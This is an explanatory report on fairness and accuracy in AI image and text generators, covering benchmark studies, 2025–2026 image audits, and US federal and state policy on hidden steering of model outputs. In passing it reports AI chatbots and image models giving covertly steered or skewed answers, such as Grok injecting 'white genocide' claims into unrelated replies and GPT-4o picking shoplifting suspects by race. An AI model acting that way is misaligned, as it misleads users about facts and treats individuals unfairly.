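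The method needs an extra call to a language model, which takes 0.3 to 0.5 seconds and may return wrong statistics. A user could also choose a target that excludes a group. When the language model finds no reliable figures, the software defaults to an even spread of skin tones. Unless the user overrode it, that default could repeat Gemini's mistake for a historical event with no published statistics. Nizam and Davis tested the method only on jobs and general descriptions such as "a smiling person", using old models including DALL-E 2. They measured skin tone rather than race.

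### Group facts and individual cases in text

Chatbots can have the same problem when they generate text. Huang and colleagues collected 19 US statistics on subjects such as income, crime and life expectancy, and wrote two kinds of question about each.

For example, the objective question about crime defines the crime rate and asks which of four racial groups has the highest one. That question has one correct answer. The subjective question describes a supermarket security guard and four people with randomly chosen names, ages, genders and races, and asks which of them is least likely to have been involved in a recent shoplifting. Huang and colleagues want the model to answer this one at random, so that it picks each group about equally often over many trials.

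They also prove that a model can't do both on the same set of questions. Let $a$ be the share of answers that match the statistics and $k$ the number of groups. The evenness of the answers, measured by entropy on a scale from 0 to 1, can't exceed

$$g_k(a) = -\frac{a \log a + (1-a)\log\frac{1-a}{k-1}}{\log k}$$

With four groups, a model that answers at random matches the statistics 25% of the time, and the evenness of its answers can reach 1. If 70% of its answers match, evenness can be at most 0.68. If they all match, evenness is 0, because the model names the same group every time it is asked the same question.

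The proof limits how fair and accurate a model can be only within a single set of questions. A question about the national crime rate shouldn't get a random answer, and statistics can't settle the guard's question. A model can do well on both kinds. GPT-4o answered 95.6% of the objective gender questions correctly and scored 97.3 out of 100 for fairness on the subjective ones. It answered only 54.6% of the objective race questions correctly, but the proof is no reason to attribute this to its fairness on other questions.

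The guard's question does involve a real tension. Suppose that 2% of group A and 1% of group B shoplift, and that one of two people, one from each group, has stolen something. If the guard knows nothing else, the odds are about two to one that it was the person from group A. A model that chooses at random therefore gives up some predictive accuracy. But always choosing group A would accuse the wrong person a third of the time, and 98% of that group don't shoplift at all. A real guard can check a camera or a receipt. The national crime rate also covers many offenses besides shoplifting, and Nizam and Davis point out that arrest records partly reflect where and how the police work. So a model can report the rate correctly and still refuse to pick a suspect by race, without contradicting itself. (Saying that the profiles don't settle the matter would be a better answer than a random name, but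 the test takes random choice as its ideal.)

Language models don't always keep group statistics separate from judgments about individuals. When Huang and colleagues put the national statistics at the start of the scenario, GPT-4o picked someone from the highest-ranked racial group in an average of 49.6% of the corresponding cases across all the statistics, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

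Their results for image models are harder to use. DALL-E 3 did best on the objective questions, with 58.4% for gender and 30.3% for race, not far above the 50% and 25% expected by chance. But the models had to produce things like a portrait of a person representing the highest crime rate, and a single portrait can't show a statistic. A model that draws a man for every question would also get a perfect fairness score.

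In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) studied language models' failures of difference awareness, the ability to treat groups differently where facts or context call for it. For example, Claude treated military fitness requirements as the same for men and women, and Gemini recommended Benedict Cumberbatch, a white British actor, to play the last emperor of China. Of the 37 earlier fairness benchmarks they reviewed, 32 rewarded models for treating groups alike.

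They wrote eight benchmarks of 2,000 questions each. Four cover facts about religion by country, who is overrepresented in which occupation, US discrimination law and grounds for asylum. One legal question is whether a clothing store that bans headwear could make an interviewee remove a baseball cap, a hijab or either. The correct answer is the cap, because US law requires employers to make reasonable accommodations for religion. In half the questions in each benchmark, the right answer is to treat the groups the same, so a model that always treats groups differently also does badly.

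The team tested ten models between September and December 2024. GPT-4o and Google's Gemma-2 9b had the highest fairness scores on two popular older benchmarks, between 0.95 and 1. On the new benchmarks they seldom scored above 0.75, while guessing would give about 0.33. More capable models were better at telling when a difference mattered, but no better at recognizing the differences themselves.

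Wang and colleagues then gave three of the larger models four standard prompts telling them to be unbiased. Difference awareness got worse in nearly every case. A model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would now answer that neither gender was. A vague instruction that many people would consider harmless thus made the models less accurate. Prompts encouraging models to notice differences led them to also treat groups differently when they shouldn't have.

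The other four benchmarks are about values. One covers whether there should be a greater effort to increase a group's representation in an occupation, and another covers who should avoid wearing a war bonnet to a costume party. People who call these models "woke" would reject some of the benchmarks' answers, so Wang and colleagues advise against averaging the eight scores. The evidence that fairness training can make models less accurate comes from the four factual benchmarks, where the instructions to be unbiased lowered scores less than on the other four.

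### What image models drew in 2025 and 2026

Recent audits mostly find that image models err more often toward too little diversity than toward too much, unlike in the Gemini episode. For *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models*, Contreras (2025) gave 13 commercial models 75 prompts that asked for people at work without mentioning gender. Contreras works for Aymara, which makes the testing software. The table shows the percentage of men in the US workforce, in the images from all 13 models combined, and in the images from two of them, OpenAI's GPT Image 1 and Amazon's Nova Canvas.

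| Type of job | 13 models | US workforce | GPT Image 1 | Nova Canvas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotypically male | 93.0% | 81.1% | 96% | 64% |
| Neutral | 68.3% | 49.8% | 88% | 44% |
| Stereotypically female | 22.5% | 17.0% | 16% | 37.5% |

Contreras concludes that the models amplify stereotypes in both directions, and writes that they drew 5.61 points fewer men in stereotypically female jobs than the US data would imply. These figures show about 5.5 points more men. If the figures are right, the models as a whole amplified the stereotype only for stereotypically male jobs. A tendency to draw men would then explain the results better, and it also fits the results for neutral jobs.

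Nova Canvas ranks first because Contreras scores models by their distance from parity. Compared with the workforce, Nova Canvas drew too few men in male jobs and too many in female ones, so the choice of reference distribution matters as much here as it did for the pictures of scientists. Each figure for a single model is based on about 25 images. That is enough to show that GPT Image 1 drew far more men than women in neutral jobs, but too few to rank models with similar scores.

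*A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (Mucher, Pham and colleagues, 2026) compared the racial makeup of images from three models with US census data, using 100 images for each of 150 prompts that named an occupation, a place or a surname. Google's Imagen 4 Fast overrepresented white people, by about 20% for occupations, whereas Google's Gemini had refused to draw white people two years earlier. All three models underrepresented Black people. Imagen 4 Fast never reached the census share of Black people where that share was above 5%, and the prompt "a person from Baltimore" was one of the clearest cases.

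Unlike the other two models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo underrepresented white people. It had the widest range of skin tones but was the least accurate of the three when measured against the census. About 45% of its images would have had to show a different group to match the census figures, compared with 31% for each of the other models. Mucher and colleagues decline to make demographic accuracy the goal. They note that 5% of US lawyers are Black and leave it to schools and other buyers to decide whether pictures of lawyers should reflect that. Gemini 2.5 Flash labeled the images by race, but both it and the human checkers were unreliable at labeling Hispanic people.

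Newer versions of Stable Diffusion haven't steadily come closer to the real share of women in different occupations. For *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) generated 8,000 images of 20 occupations with four versions of the model. Men made up 77.0% of the people drawn by version 1.5, 77.3% for version 2.1, 81.0% for SDXL and 70.1% for version 3 Medium. On average, all four underrepresented women compared with the US workforce, by 20 to 31 percentage points. Women make up 82% of social workers but only about 20% of those drawn by SDXL. Drawing more women would make these pictures both more accurate and less stereotyped.

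Klassert, Ulges and Fu (2026), in *BAFIS*, found no such amplification when they compared five models with German labor statistics. In technical jobs, four of the five drew a smaller share of men than the official figures show. The German job categories only roughly matched those in the prompts, so this doesn't refute the American results, but it does show how much a finding of amplification can depend on the country and the jobs chosen. The language of the prompt also mattered. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium drew white faces 68% of the time for English prompts and 97% for German ones.

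The results for DALL-E 3 conflict even more. Klassert and colleagues found about equal numbers of men and women, making it the least skewed of their five models. Hammad and Sowah had found more women than men in 28 of 30 professions. *The Digital Mirror* (Leppälampi, Hyrynsalmi and Vanhala, 2025), which tested DALL-E 3 through ChatGPT in March and April 2024, found women underrepresented relative to Finnish labor statistics. Women appeared in 3.2% of the images for jobs that are roughly gender-balanced in Finland, and in 46.8% for jobs that are more than 90% female.

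The three sets of results are hard to reconcile, and the studies may not, in effect, have tested the same system. They accessed DALL-E 3 in different ways, at different times and with different wording, and a language model rewrote the prompts before they reached the image model. A small change in OpenAI's instructions to that language model could have reversed the results without any change to the image model. An outside audit of such a product measures the whole system on the day of the test, so its results can go out of date without anyone outside the company knowing.

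OpenAI's GPT Image 1 seems closer to the male-leaning models than to the DALL-E 3 that Hammad and Sowah tested. Contreras's results suggest this, and Gupta and Brown report 68.5% men for it across five occupations, compared with 84.5% for the Stable Diffusion models. That comparison favors GPT Image 1 because Gupta and Brown chose the five occupations on which the Stable Diffusion models had been most stereotyped. It also rests on 100 images, which can't yield exactly 68.5%, so that figure may be wrong. Neither study can show whether OpenAI has stopped adding demographic words to prompts or still adds them with less effect.

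## US federal policy from discrimination rules to accuracy rules, 2022–2026

The federal government was mainly concerned with AI systems that discriminate until 2025, when it turned against hidden steering of AI models. In October 2022 the White House published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a nonbinding document that included protection from algorithmic discrimination among its five principles. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that told agencies to guard against such discrimination in areas like tenant screening, public benefits and hiring by federal contractors. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office.

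Those policies mostly concerned decisions about people, not depictions of them. If screening software wrongly ranks women below men, a particular woman loses a job interview, and she may be able to sue under laws that predate AI. An image generator that draws every engineer as a man may strengthen a stereotype, but it doesn't deny anyone a job. The American Civil Liberties Union, or ACLU (2026), similarly distinguishes discrimination in hiring, housing or lending, which it considers conduct that governments may regulate, from a developer's choices about what a model writes or draws, which it considers speech protected by the First Amendment.

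For a set of pictures, accuracy means matching some reference distribution, while for a hiring tool it means finding the qualified applicants. The ACLU cites a LinkedIn algorithm that recommended men over women because the men looked for jobs more aggressively, not because they were better qualified. Correcting that bias would have made the algorithm better at finding qualified applicants.

### Conditions on federal purchases

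Trump signed Executive Order 14319, the White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), on July 23, 2025. Its first example is the Gemini episode, though it doesn't name Google. The order says a major model changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings because its developer had trained it "to prioritize DEI requirements at the cost of accuracy". It defines diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) to include "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs". Read literally, that covers any diversity intervention, even one that makes pictures of scientists better reflect the real workforce.

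Under the order, federal agencies may buy only large language models (LLMs) that follow two principles. The first, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, bars models from manipulating answers in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". It also bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgments into a model's outputs unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

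Under that exception, a federal employee could still ask for a picture of a racially mixed group of engineers, and a vendor could apparently keep a diversity default as long as users could easily find out about it. The words OpenAI secretly added to DALL-E 2 prompts in 2022 would not have qualified. But the exception applies only to the neutrality principle. If a user asks for a factual picture of the US Senate in 1850, an inaccurate one is still untruthful even if the vendor has disclosed the steering.

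The order applies only to federal purchasing, and in it the White House advised caution about regulating how privately sold models work. But a company that sells the same model to the government and to private customers might still change it for both. The order's best-known example is about pictures, but its binding rules cover only LLMs, which it defines as models that generate "natural-language responses". Gemini's pictures came from a separate image model, although a chatbot passed the requests along.

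Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told agencies how to apply the order. Russell Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget, and lawyers usually call this memo M-26-04. Agencies must ask every LLM vendor for four things:

- a policy on acceptable uses
- a "card" summarizing the model, system or data, which often covers training, known risks and test scores
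- tutorials or other guides for users
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the two principles

An agency that wants more assurance can also ask for the system prompt, the kinds of output the vendor filters, the methods and results of its bias tests, and any changes it made to comply with another government's rules, which would include those of a US state. Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing policies. They must make compliance a material term of each new contract, so that they can end the contract if a vendor refuses to fix a violation. The order makes such a vendor pay for removing the model.

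Vought referred agencies to sample contract terms from the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency. National security systems are exempt, though he encouraged the agencies that run them to follow the memo where they can. Agencies should use the guidance "where practicable" for image generators and other models that aren't LLMs. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

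The memo contains no accuracy test, passing score or reference distribution. Vendors submit documents, and each agency decides whether they are good enough. The memo also doesn't specify what a bias test should measure, beyond mentioning pairs of prompts on political topics. Wang, Phan and colleagues found that most older fairness benchmarks reward models for treating groups alike. A vendor could therefore submit a high score that it earned partly by ignoring real differences between groups, which could work against the order's purpose.

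### The theory that hidden steering is deception

On the day Vought issued his memo, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which went beyond purchasing. It set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws. It also gave the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, 90 days to explain when federal law overrides state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models. The FTC published its proposal on July 1, 2026, almost four months late, under the title *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Both of its commissioners had approved it. The Federal Register still listed the statement as a proposal at the end of August, and there is no sign that the FTC has since made it final.

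The proposal relies on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans deceptive business practices. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. AI companies tell the public, openly or by implication, that their systems try to give the best answer that technology and resources allow. The FTC quotes advertising such as "Like an expert in your pocket".
2. Users believe this. The FTC cites a report that they accept AI answers without checking them more than 90% of the time.
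3. A company that secretly steers answers toward a goal its users didn't set and wouldn't expect therefore misleads them, whatever its motive.
4. The company can avoid liability by disclosing the steering, but the disclosure must be prominent and persistent enough to change what users expect.

The FTC is not targeting ordinary errors. In a footnote, it distinguishes steering by design from hallucinations, the false statements that models produce because of technical limits. It also accepts that systems balance accuracy against goals such as brevity, and that users may ask for something inaccurate, for example in fiction (summarized by the law firm Spencer Fane).

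The FTC's main example is a company that secretly trains a model to distort its answers to factual questions "to correct what the developer believes are 'historical injustices' in the facts" (quoted by the law firm Arnold & Porter, 2026). The evidence that any company does this is thin. *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement* (2026) traces the evidence to a single Fox News article about remarks by an Anthropic employee. Sayyed suggests that the FTC hold itself to something like the standard of proof it sets for advertisers.

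Gemini's 2024 images would have been a better example, since users couldn't see the steering and some requests concerned historical facts. For a prompt like "a CEO", the theory is harder to apply because it depends on what users expect. Sayyed points out that relying on an answer doesn't show what a person believes about how the company trained the model, so he wants surveys or similar evidence. The survey by Richter, Krügel and Uhl is somewhat relevant, but it measured which gender mix people wanted to see, not what they thought a company had promised.

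### Whether "accuracy" can be a legal standard

In *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026), Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation object that no unaltered model exists to compare a steered one with. A model trained on text learns statistical patterns in language, which are not the same as facts about the world. To make it useful, developers then train it further, often on people's judgments of which answers are better, and those judgments reflect values. The three groups accept that accuracy has a clear meaning for software that diagnoses a disease from labeled data, but they call the concept incoherent when applied to a chatbot's behavior as a whole.

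The FTC can answer this objection without a value-free model. A company deceives its customers when what it tells them differs from what it built, and a company that instructs its model to misreport a statistic knows about the difference. The three groups concede that individual facts in an answer can be right or wrong. The objection is much stronger for requests without a single right answer, including most of the image requests in this dispute. Sayyed would therefore limit the theory to things people can verify, such as whether a system followed a stated constraint or consulted the sources it named.

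The three groups also object that the policy would make the government a judge of truth. They ask readers to imagine a federal agency deciding whether a newspaper had put ideology ahead of accuracy and must print a warning. They say a later administration could use the same power to promote its own views on climate science or American history. They argue that the current administration can't be trusted with it either, because the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention now rejects the statement that vaccines do not cause autism.

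In *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, Kevin Moriarty (2026), a lawyer who advised a former FTC chair, reads the proposal more narrowly. He argues that it covers what companies claim about their models, not what the models write. On his reading, a company may make its chatbot as "woke" as it likes, as long as it doesn't tell customers or imply that it has done otherwise. The FTC already brings similar cases over false claims about AI products, and even the three groups support those. But this argument works best for express promises. If the FTC treats nearly every AI product as carrying an implied promise of the best possible answer, it will often have to decide what the best answer was before it can show that a company steered away from it.

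Sayyed, who agrees with the FTC that hidden objectives can be deceptive, thinks its choice of examples makes this worse. The proposal warns about "equity" and left-wing ideology but exempts cybersecurity limits and refusals to produce content that the First Amendment doesn't protect. A user whose request fails because of a hidden safety rule has also been steered away from her goal. The FTC could answer that people expect safety rules but not political ones. That is plausible, but the FTC has offered no evidence for it. The three groups add that the FTC took no action against xAI when its chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers on unrelated topics. That looks like the steering the proposal describes, but with different politics.

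The constitutional question is open. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated social media companies' choices about which posts to show as protected expression. The ACLU and the three groups argue that choices about a model's outputs deserve the same protection. Sayyed notes that the court didn't decide whether that protection extends to AI.

### Colorado's law and the claim to override it

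Executive Order 14365 criticized a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination on the ground that it might force companies to build ideology into their models. Colorado has since repealed and replaced that law. According to Spencer Fane, the FTC maintains that under the new version, as under the old one, fear of liability for unequal effects on protected groups could push companies to alter their models' outputs without telling users. The FTC concludes that Section 5 overrides state law where the two conflict.

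The new law takes effect on January 1, 2027. It covers automated systems that materially influence decisions about education, jobs, housing, loans, insurance, health care and public benefits. Developers must document their systems, and businesses that use them must notify the people affected. The law also divides responsibility between developers and users when someone sues under existing discrimination law. It excludes AI systems not intended for such decisions, so it wouldn't regulate how often an ordinary image generator depicts women. The FTC has nevertheless applied an argument to this law that grew out of AI-generated pictures.

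Accuracy and equal treatment may conflict in that setting too. Suppose a lender buys software that predicts who will repay a loan, and its developer secretly adjusts the scores to make approval rates more even. If the original scores were accurate, the lender has bought worse predictions. But the developer could satisfy both the state and the FTC by telling the lender about the adjustment. This is why Moriarty, Sayyed and the three groups all consider the preemption claim weak. A policy statement also lacks the force of law, and the three groups say the FTC has identified no state law that requires deception. Moriarty notes that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, once called the type of preemption the proposal relies on "an incoherent doctrine".

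A company that misleads its customers can't defend itself by pointing to a state law, and none of these critics disputes this narrower version of the claim. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also agrees with the FTC that state AI laws raise free speech problems, though it warns the agency against reading its own powers too broadly. The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* disputes the premise that correcting a bias makes a system less accurate. The LinkedIn case suggests that the effect on accuracy depends on whether the original output was accurate.

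### Stereotypes that no one asked for

Suppose an image generator asked for 100 scientists draws 96 men and four women, the same ratio SDXL produced in a smaller sample, and nobody at the company told it to. The neutrality principle in Executive Order 14319 doesn't apply, because it covers only judgments that developers "intentionally encode". The truth-seeking principle doesn't require intent, so a chatbot that told a federal employee that 96% of scientists were men would violate it. That principle may not apply to the images, though, because a request for a picture of a scientist isn't clearly a request for factual information, and the memo covers image generators only where agencies find that practicable.

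The FTC's proposal probably doesn't cover a skew that a model picked up from web captions either, because that looks more like a technical limitation than like steering. That distinction is harder to maintain once the company knows about the skew. OpenAI, for example, found that its safety filters had made a test model more skewed toward men, and corrected the problem. If it had released the model unchanged, the extra skew would have been a known result of a design decision made for a purpose other than accuracy. On the FTC's reasoning, that might count as undisclosed steering, unless users expect safety filters to have such effects.

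Advertising claims are a simpler route to liability. A company that promises representative pictures but delivers heavily skewed ones could be liable whether or not it intended the skew. Sayyed's precedents include the FTC's January 2025 order against IntelliVision, which had advertised its facial recognition software as free of racial and gender bias.

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a national security think tank, supports the proposal but wants it to cover more than deliberate steering. Its *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) calls the proposal "an important step" but raises concerns about foreign propaganda that enters models through their training data and the websites they consult. The foundation reports that media aligned with foreign states are overrepresented in American chatbots' answers about international conflicts,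 partly because those outlets publish a great deal and don't charge readers. It wants companies to disclose such influence even if they never sought it. Although the foundation doesn't make this argument, the same reasoning would seem to apply to stereotypes, since they also come from whatever material is most abundant, and users can't see them in the training data either.

Under current rules, a company takes on more legal risk by secretly correcting a skew than by leaving it alone, even when the correction would bring its pictures closer to the actual makeup of the workforce. It can lower that risk by disclosing the correction, which Executive Order 14319 lets vendors do partly by disclosing their system prompts. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation think a general duty to publish system prompts might survive a First Amendment challenge, because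 the text already exists and the company wouldn't have to describe its own beliefs. They cite a 2026 study in which 89% of participants favored some such transparency. But a rule limited to system prompts might not have covered the words that OpenAI's software added to individual DALL-E 2 requests, and it wouldn't reveal a skew the model had learned in training.
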